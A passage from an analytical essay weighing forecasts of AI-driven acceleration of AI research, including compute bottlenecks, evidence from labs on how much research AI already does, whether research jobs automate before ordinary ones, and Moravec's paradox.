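The magazine adds that AI systems doing research also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. It argues that a laboratory short of computing power should not run such systems at all unless their ideas are better than those of its best human researchers. This goes too far, since AI systems can also write code, monitor experiments and stop unpromising ones early. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.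 The company evidently thinks running these models is worth having fewer chips for experiments.

### Improvements that need larger models

Erdil also argues that many of the most important innovations in AI seem to work only with a lot of computing power. If so, software progress has depended on hardware growth, and its past speed is a poor guide to what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. This objection would hold even if researchers could do without most experiments.

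Later work supports him. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, which found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training was equivalent to 2.5 times more computing power a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues also work through an extreme example in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that example, even a brilliant automated workforce soon runs out of improvements it can use. No one knows how close reality is to this extreme.

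Erdil gives a tenfold acceleration a 10 percent chance. He thinks a software-only singularity is about as likely as not if his arguments fail, so his estimate implies roughly a one-in-five chance that they do.

### Davidson's replies

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson answers the argument about experiments. He calls it one of the strongest objections to a software-only loop, but thinks estimates from the rest of the economy are weak evidence about AI research.

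Such estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while the loop would multiply the number of researchers by many powers of ten. They also tend to cover short periods, before firms have reorganized to use extra workers. Studies of longer periods find higher elasticities, and fast AI researchers might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks. Finally, AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, which does not happen when a factory hires more people.

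Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but six exceeds the limit of five that the manufacturing estimate implies even with unlimited researchers. Anyone who accepts the guess must therefore reject either the estimate of 0.7 or the equal weights.

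Economists' estimates of the elasticity run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speedup to between 2 and 100 times. Davidson also finds any limit below 10 hard to believe, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop them early and optimize every part of the system. He grants that a skeptic could accept a low limit. His view rests on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has tested it.

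Another reply, which would change the result more, is that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Efficiency then raises both inputs together, so research input is again proportional to A, and the loop needs only an r above 1, whatever the elasticity of substitution.

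A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Better algorithms do not make these more plentiful if laboratories use the savings to train more capable models. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress had not slowed by 2025, even though the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier because the largest training runs had grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. This is good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers and total computing power rose steeply over the same decade and could have made up for the shortage.

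Davidson also argues that there may be several routes to better AI, such as improved training data or better tools built around existing models, and that a shortage of compute would have to block all of them to stop the loop. He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, research could go at most about 32 times as fast as it does today, and a thousand times as many researchers would make it about ten times faster. Shortages of compute would then matter mainly in the later stages of the loop.

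Even so, Davidson puts the chance of a large software explosion at only 10 to 40 percent. He means that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. This measure counts both chips and the efficiency of the software on them. At a threefold gain a year, that much growth would take more than ten years. Erdil gives a 10 percent chance to a similar event, which requires only a few months of tenfold speed but must happen within ten years. Davidson writes that he is not sure he disagrees with Epoch's researchers about the conclusion.

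Davidson also worked with Houlden to estimate how much progress would follow once AI could fully automate AI research. They give about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. They assume that software can become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits.

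### What laboratory data show about the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies' mix of researchers and compute responded to changes in the price of each. If a company buys much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper, that suggests it can use one in place of the other.

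Their basic model gave an elasticity well above 1, about 2.6 in their first calculations, which means researchers could easily substitute for compute. A second model, which accounted for the growing cost of near-frontier experiments, gave an elasticity close to zero, which means adding researchers without adding such experiments would achieve almost nothing. The only direct estimate can therefore support either side, depending on how near-frontier experiments are treated, which is also the question that divides Davidson from the skeptics.

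The data cannot show which of the two models is correct. Whitfill and Wu had to infer each company's research computing from its training runs, using a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, and their staff counts include people who do no research. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, conclude from the study that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments must do so.

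### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop already is while people still do part of the research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In their data, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. They assume that efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. Under that assumption, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research productivity, which is an increase of about 15 percent per point.

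They compare this with the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. The newer model scores 16 points higher, so at 15 percent per point, research at Anthropic should have become more than nine times as productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the AI evaluator METR, would work out at about 4 percent per point.

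They therefore conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues likewise write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. Both findings fit the broad-automation view for now.

The margin is less secure than it looks, because estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold. If the true figure were tenfold and the other numbers stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, and the 9 percent implied by Anthropic's survey would exceed it. But the threshold could also be higher, because OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the use of coding models suggests that research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year.

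Tadepalli's calculation from October 2026 has the same weak point. He treats AI research as a collection of tasks and shows that both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets out of each chip must grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only the range of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more work. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold, and 3.45 for the range of tasks, well above it.

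The loop sustains itself in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, a figure he warns is not a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters more than uncertainty about all his other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress leads to an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. His result is therefore close to Erdil and Barnett's "about as likely as not" for the case where research effort is the only input, and it does not test their main reason for doubt.

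Self-sustaining progress might also be narrower than the AI 2027 scenario assumes. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in the near term for tasks with easily checked results, such as mathematics and making code run faster, than for the broader abilities most jobs require. Some of these gains have low limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A burst of progress on such tasks would be evidence against the claim that software cannot speed itself up, but it could have little effect on much of the economy. The risk is that a narrow system might discover a more general method of learning that speeds up progress in other fields too.

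Forecasters disagree about how soon any of this could happen. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (chips and software combined) would triple by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8 percent. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, is less cautious. Its November 2026 forecast update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

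Better evidence would have to come mostly from inside the laboratories. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and testing whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. As an easier first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

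## Whether research jobs are automated before ordinary jobs

Even if AI research cannot speed itself up very far, AI might still transform science before it changes most workplaces. In a March 2025 Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett predict the opposite order. Coding, mathematics and data analysis seemed the easiest tasks to automate at the time, and AI would "first automate science, then automate everything else" if research consisted mainly of these tasks. But they argue that a researcher's job also includes many tasks that take more than reasoning.

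They argue that by the time AI could do every part of a scientist's job, it could already do most other jobs. Suppose AI could do nine out of ten kinds of task, spread at random across occupations. It could then do every task in about 66 percent of jobs with four kinds of task, but only 23 percent of jobs with 14. The argument therefore holds only if research is more varied, or harder, than ordinary work.

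### The tasks of a medical scientist

Erdil and Barnett took their main example from O\*NET, the American government's database of occupations, which lists the tasks in each job and scores their importance. They asked whether purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability would be enough for each of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. They guessed that it would be enough for six: standardizing drug dosages and manufacturing procedures, teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, conferring with health officials and industry, and advising doctors and other researchers.

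Only the work on dosages and procedures is among the five most important tasks. The other four are handling toxic materials safely, evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms, planning and directing studies of disease, and preparing tissue samples.

Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that require someone to be physically present. They concluded that much of research involves physical work or carrying out long projects independently.

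Neither set of labels comes from people who do these jobs, and some are debatable. Erdil and Barnett count conferring with health officials as reasoning alone, although they name coordination with other people among the further skills that research requires. They count planning a study as needing more than reasoning, although a scientist can do much of it in writing.

Importance scores are also a poor guide to how scientists spend their time. The six reasoning tasks make up 43 percent of the list and 40 percent of the total importance score, so weighting the tasks by importance hardly changes the result. But if writing articles and grant applications takes up half of a scientist's week, AI could take over much more of the work than either figure suggests.

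A more serious problem is that Erdil and Barnett label only research occupations. Their examples of ordinary jobs are retail worker, real estate agent and IT professional. Much retail work requires someone to be in the shop, so the same test would also rate much of it as hard to automate. The labels support the claim that research is hard to automate completely, but the prediction that ordinary jobs will be automated first also depends on those jobs being easier to automate.

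Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which needs no tissue samples or toxic materials. People can do nearly all of it at a computer, so the need for physical work will not delay its automation. AI's slow progress in managing long projects, coordinating with others and judging results might delay it instead. Erdil and Barnett's example is therefore most convincing for laboratory sciences such as biology, and less convincing for AI research, the one field whose automation could speed up AI itself.

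### Some tasks, most of the work or the whole job

The claim that AI will automate research early could mean that AI will do some research tasks, do most of the work, or replace researchers entirely. Erdil and Barnett's argument concerns only complete replacement.

Automating most of a researcher's work could greatly speed up research even if no researcher lost a job. If AI could do 36 hours of a researcher's 40-hour week almost instantly, the researcher could spend the whole week on the remaining tasks and complete up to ten times as many projects, given enough computing power for the experiments. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

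Anthropic has since described a future of this kind in one of its scenarios, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People would still set the direction of research while AI did most of the work, and a company of 100 people could do what now takes an organization of 100,000.

Erdil and the other founders of Mechanize made a similar distinction about software engineering in May 2025. They predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code without immediately eliminating most engineering jobs. They pointed out that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already produce nearly all machine code. Web developers in 2000 had to write long programs for features that now take a few lines, yet the number of software engineers grew over the next 25 years.

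They expect engineers to spend more of their time deciding what an application should do, planning features, testing and coordinating teams. They would call the profession fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with engineering expertise. By then, they think, AI will probably have taken over a large share of office jobs. They therefore suggest that software engineering could be among the first office jobs that AI starts to automate and among the last that it fully automates.

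The prediction about code has come true at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company adopted in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The engineers evidently spend their time differently now, though research has not necessarily increased as much as code.

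The prediction that engineering will be among the last jobs to be automated depends heavily on how the job is defined. If engineers keep moving to whatever AI cannot do, their profession will survive until AI can do almost everything on a computer. But the same is true of accountants, who could move from bookkeeping to advising clients. If every occupation can change in this way, most office jobs will disappear at about the same time. To compare occupations, we have to ask how much of their present work AI can do, and by that measure software engineering is among the first to be automated.

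### How much of AI research AI already does

O\*NET is too coarse for measuring the automation of AI research. The closest occupation it lists is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of its 15 tasks is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than 60 narrower tasks, such as watching a training run for problems or keeping a large cluster of chips working. The paper splits a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times.

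They also rate each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI does. They call the ratings subjective and warn that the list describes how people do research now. AI systems might not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos that summarize results for colleagues, or might make progress in ways that no human team uses.

Anthropic applied this scale to its own research and development in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported. AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90 percent, which implies the following breakdown:

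| Rating | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing, or helps with work that a person mostly does | Under 10% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close direction | 64–74% |
| 4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general request, under supervision | 26% |
| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task with little or no human involvement | None in any measured area |

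People still closely directed about two-thirds of Anthropic's AI R&D work. Anthropic compiled the figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. It acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring this and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise since February is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages deserve little weight until someone outside the company can check them.

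OpenAI describes a similar division of labor. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

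Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could manage without such help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they show that doing all the engineering is not enough to produce acceptable research.

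People and AI divide programming work outside the laboratories much as they do inside them. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

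Anthropic's AI development has sped up substantially even though people still do some of the work. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff told METR that AI sped up the work mainly by assisting researchers, not by working autonomously.

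These findings are hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If METR is right on both points, then Erdil and Barnett are right that replacing researchers is hard, but AI can still greatly speed up research without replacing them.

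### Coding and AI research are ahead of most office work

AI has advanced further in coding and AI research than in most office work, which counts against the order Erdil and Barnett predicted, at least in its simple form. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI asked AI agents to do three tasks from his own job. Claude Code built a working but inaccurate copy of an interactive economic model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that he would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the text of a finished article to a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

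The researcher thought AI had an even chance of managing the coding task by late 2027, the publishing task by mid-2028 and the article by about the end of 2028. Publishing the article was the most routine of the three, yet he expected AI to manage the complex programming task first. These are one person's tests of models that newer ones have since overtaken, and some routine jobs fit the prediction better. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic found that Claude could do large parts of the work of both data entry keyers and database architects.

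Some of the gap may reflect how quickly organizations adopt AI rather than what it can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, but the Epoch researcher noted that AI's economic effects were still small. An AI company can use a new model before releasing it, and its staff know better than most how to use it. But Erdil and Barnett were forecasting AI's effects on the economy, not just its abilities, so slow adoption outside AI companies is also evidence against the order they predicted.

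They can answer that their prediction is about a researcher's whole job, which nobody has automated. AI has not taken over a large share of ordinary jobs either, so the prediction in this form is still untested.

They can also answer that programming is ordinary work. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, or roughly $225 billion a year in total. It has about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, or about $25 billion. An AI company looking for revenue would start with programming even if it had no interest in automating its own research.

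*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 essay on an online forum, argues that every laboratory serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, because each improvement helps it make the next one. It adds that these laboratories work on automating other jobs mainly to raise money, and that they can record their own researchers at work for training data. On this view, the automation of AI research will be fairly steady, while teachers and novelists will see little change until laboratories turn to their work, and then a great deal at once.

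Erdil and Barnett expected laboratories to find it more profitable to build agents for ordinary office work, such as browsing the web and using commercial software, than to automate AI research. Progress in programming cannot test this prediction, because programming both earns revenue and speeds up AI research. Progress in work that has little market outside AI laboratories, such as choosing experiments or monitoring training runs, would be better evidence. If AI mastered this work before office work of similar difficulty, that would suggest that laboratories are prioritizing their own research.

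The forum essay also acknowledges a serious obstacle. Researchers need to recognize promising ideas, and nobody knows how to train a model to do this well, because it can take a long time to find out whether an idea was good. Laboratories can automate coding, debugging and experiment monitoring without solving this problem. That would make their researchers much faster, but people would still choose the ideas.

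Erdil and Barnett's prediction that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it automates research may soon be tested. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found near-full automation of its research plausible by the end of 2027. This is a bold extrapolation, since in August 2026 Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. If either date is right, the prediction will hold only if AI takes over those ordinary jobs within about a year and a half.

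## Moravec's paradox and the skills expected to be automated last

Erdil and Barnett draw on Moravec's paradox to predict which jobs AI will take over first. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move.

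Computers far surpassed people at arithmetic decades before they matched them at some visual tasks. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and had reached 707 digits by 1873, but a mistake spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989, a new computer produced more than a billion digits during a few months of testing. Computers did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

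Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement contain "a billion years of experience" of the world, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec thought people find abstract thought hard because they have not yet mastered it, not because it is especially difficult in itself. He expected machines to acquire the older skills eventually. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary processing power and memory in the 2020s.

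### Erdil's version of the argument

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's age alone cannot explain the pattern. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore adds that getting better at the skill must have greatly helped animals to survive and reproduce, as it did with perception and movement, which are also old. Communicating well does little for an animal whose companions communicate badly, so natural selection hardly improved communication until human culture began to develop quickly.

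Erdil argues that evolution can't have written most skills into the brain directly, and must have improved the brain's structure and its way of learning. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, but recording the strength of every connection in the brain would take about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computing power as a brain and learn from far more data, so he infers that the brain has better algorithms for the tasks people still do better.

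Differences between people offer a rough test of which skills AI will automate last. Strong natural selection for a skill leaves little variation in it, so nearly everyone sees and walks well, while one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil expects AI to do a task sooner when there is a wider gap between typical people and the best, given equal training.

On this basis, Erdil expected AI to make early progress on the reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, novels and music, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their jobs demand less dexterity. Erdil calls this picture speculative and says he has less evidence for it than he would like.

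He lists the reasoning in AI research among the skills he expects to be automated early, so his prediction that ordinary jobs will be automated first depends on the rest of a researcher's job being hard for AI. In April 2025, Erdil extended the paradox to tasks that require acting independently, working with images as well as text, or keeping track of a lot of information. That month he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, that animals already have many of the abilities a worker needs, including the pursuit of long-term goals.

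Erdil concludes that AI's advantage shrinks as it takes on more human work. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the kind of work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. The full argument has four steps:

1. Evolution made brains very efficient at skills that are old and valuable for survival.
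2. AI is therefore slow to master these skills.
3. Acting independently for long periods and coping with the unexpected are skills of this kind.
4. Most jobs need them, so AI will at first be expensive and not much faster than people at the work it has yet to take over.

### Evolutionary age and training data

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay published in AI as Normal Technology. He writes that nobody has tested it, and that it seems true because AI researchers ignore the tasks that don't fit. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and computers, and predicting hit songs is hard for both. If researchers leave out tasks like these, the only ones left are hard for people and easy for AI, or the reverse.

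Narayanan also denies that reasoning is easy for AI. Early programs reasoned well only in closed settings with fixed rules, such as chess, and failed in open-ended ones because they lacked common sense. This is a bigger problem for Moravec's original claim than for Erdil's, since Erdil and Barnett count common sense among the skills that are hard for AI. They and Narayanan agree that success on neatly defined problems is weak evidence that AI can do a whole job.

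Computer vision fits Erdil's argument less well. AI became much better at recognizing objects around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, even though seeing is one of the oldest and most valuable skills animals have and language is one of the newest. If evolutionary age determined the order, AI should have mastered language first. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the necessary ideas by the 1980s and made the breakthrough once they began using graphics chips.

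They also had large collections of labeled photographs by then. Erdil's theory allows for this, because he expects AI to learn a task sooner if it can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Predictions based on evolutionary age and on data usually agree, since people have written a great deal about mathematics and very little about how to pick up a cup. For object recognition they differed, and the prediction based on data was more accurate. This is only one case, and recognizing objects is only part of seeing. But unlike a skill's evolutionary age, a shortage of data is something companies can change, for example by building simulated workplaces.

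Erdil defends his method by arguing that forecasters have little else to go on when AI cannot do a task at all. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which mentions neither programming nor answering questions. Anyone who extended the trends in that table would have missed most of what followed. Erdil also disagreed with a 2023 study that treated the need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would be hard for language models to automate. AI's progress in programming and research since then supports him on this point.

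### Whether agency is an old skill

Patel objected in the interview that long-range planning separates people from other animals, so it must have evolved recently, and on Erdil's theory AI should learn it quickly. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that people differ from them mainly because language and culture give people much better information to learn from. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any human skill builds on something that animals can do.

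Erdil's own test also implies, awkwardly, that running a large organization for years should be one of the easier skills for AI. The test treats wide variation in a skill as a sign that it is easy to automate, and he writes that senior managers differ enormously in their ability to lead a company. He does put parts of management in the early group, and says a lack of data is a particularly severe obstacle to automating management.

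Using a computer is another difficult case, because no brain evolved to handle menus and browser tabs. Erdil could answer that computer use depends on older abilities, such as noticing that something has changed and adjusting a plan. The best evidence for this answer comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators. The tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent filing an expense claim has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a message that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

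In June 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks and had an average partial-completion score of 54.8 percent. The same model scored 83.5 percent on an older version of the benchmark with much shorter tasks. The agents could click, type and write code well enough, but they failed because they forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

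These failures fit Erdil's description of what AI lacks. But agents don't have to work the way people do. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an agent system from August, lets its agent type commands directly to the operating system as well as use the screen, so it can avoid some of the visual work. Its scores on OSWorld 2.0 are therefore not comparable with most of the official ones, which come from agents that only use the screen.

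### How quickly agents are improving

METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports a time horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In a July note, METR (2026) observed that many comparisons with people stop being useful once models get very good.

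The time horizons also come mostly from tasks that suit AI. Erdil complained to Patel that METR's tasks had to be compact and have clear scoring rules, while real work often begins with vague instructions and a lot of existing code. According to Epoch AI's February newsletter, time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen. At the larger ratio, a five-hour horizon shrinks to three minutes.

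However, the newsletter also reports that horizons on these visual tasks are growing about as fast as the others, at roughly two doublings a year. A 40- to 100-fold gap is between five and seven doublings, so computer use would be about three years behind software tasks if both trends continued. Three years is a long time for an AI company, but it is a small part of a forecast that runs to 2045.

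Agents have improved fastest at handling unfamiliar situations. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a system must work out the rules and goals of small game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best AI score at the benchmark's release was 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores are from the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent on a harness with OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in its context, so much of the remaining difficulty seems to have been keeping track of earlier events.

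When Patel asked Besiroglu what would change his mind, he named a similar but harder test, in which an AI system would have to download a new game it had never seen, with no online guides, and play it to the end. The environments in ARC-AGI-3 are far smaller than a commercial game, so Astra has not passed his test. But if hundreds of millions of years of selection had made the ability to cope with the unfamiliar exceptionally hard to reproduce, a rise in scores from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months would be very surprising.

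The evidence on agency is therefore mixed. Erdil was right that agents would lag behind AI's performance on exam questions and programming problems, and they make the kinds of mistakes he described. The speed of their improvement suggests that the delay is more likely to last a few years than decades. OSWorld 2.0 is the best reason for caution, since many jobs need every step done correctly, although newer models have overtaken the one behind the 20.6 percent result.

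### Whether new abilities stay expensive

Erdil's speed figures compare technologies of different ages. Engineers had spent about 80 years making electronic computers faster at arithmetic, while Deep Research was less than three months old when he wrote. Part of the difference may reflect how new the agent was. He expects the first human-level systems to make up for their worse algorithms with more computing power, which would make them expensive at first, but this leaves open how long they will stay expensive.

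*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with AI falls about five- to tenfold a year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate a 13-fold fall, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. They found that prices drop fastest for new abilities, by about 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent after two years.

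This counts against the idea that new abilities stay expensive, but the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and puzzles. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes one of the measures, which is the cost of answering a single multiple-choice question. An agent that works for hours has many more chances to waste effort than a model answering one question.

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The other estimates show a much faster decline, partly because they are based on the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's covers the whole market. Average list prices rose slightly over the period, so the whole decline came from better models.

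A lower price per token does not make a job cheaper if the agent uses many more tokens to do it. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per finished task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen, because Zhu had token counts from only one point in time, the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to earlier months. The paper's November revision withdraws a per-task result from the August version.

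Prices differ widely between models. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost an average of $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with a GLM model, about 150 times less. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 used less than a fifth as many tokens as Opus but completed only about 13 percent of tasks. The price of an attempt also understates the price of a finished job, because an agent that succeeds 20.6 percent of the time needs about five attempts for each success, and someone has to check which attempt worked.

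Rising costs per task would not alone prove Erdil right. Epoch AI's reply to Toby Ord points out that harder tasks often take more steps. If a task costs ten times as much as an earlier one but would also take a person ten times as long, AI's advantage has not changed. Testing Erdil's claim would require comparing the costs of agents and people on the same long tasks over several years.

He could be right that AI has little advantage on tasks it has just learned, even if it can do each one cheaply a few years later. High costs would then delay the automation of each task by a few years, and any longer delay would have to come from AI being slow to learn the task in the first place.

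### Physical skills

The paradox still applies in its original form to physical work. Perception and movement clearly meet Erdil's conditions, and robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from. Erdil thinks a single H100, Nvidia's chip for AI data centers, has about as much raw processing power as a brain, so the hardware Moravec predicted has arrived, although it is expensive. Robots still can't replace plumbers, which suggests that Erdil is right to look for the brain's advantage in its algorithms rather than its computing power.

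There is less evidence on how long this will last. In March 2025, Erdil wrote that robotics lacked high-quality benchmarks and that AI systems would do very poorly on them if they existed. He also warned that AI abilities often appear suddenly, so such scores should not be extended in a straight line, which might put success decades or centuries away. Narayanan agrees that a breakthrough in robotics could come at any time, as one did in computer vision, and thinks the paradox gives people false comfort about their jobs. Neither supports his view with measurements of what robots can do.

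Driving is the clearest example of a physical skill that AI has learned. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that such cars are now much safer than human drivers. Developing them took a long time, as the paradox would predict, but it did not require matching the brain's general ability to see and move. Driving requires only a few movements, mainly steering, accelerating and braking. A plumber has to reach into cramped spaces and judge by touch how tight a fitting is, so the success of self-driving cars is stronger evidence of progress in perception than in manual dexterity.

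## Learning from simulated work and from deployment

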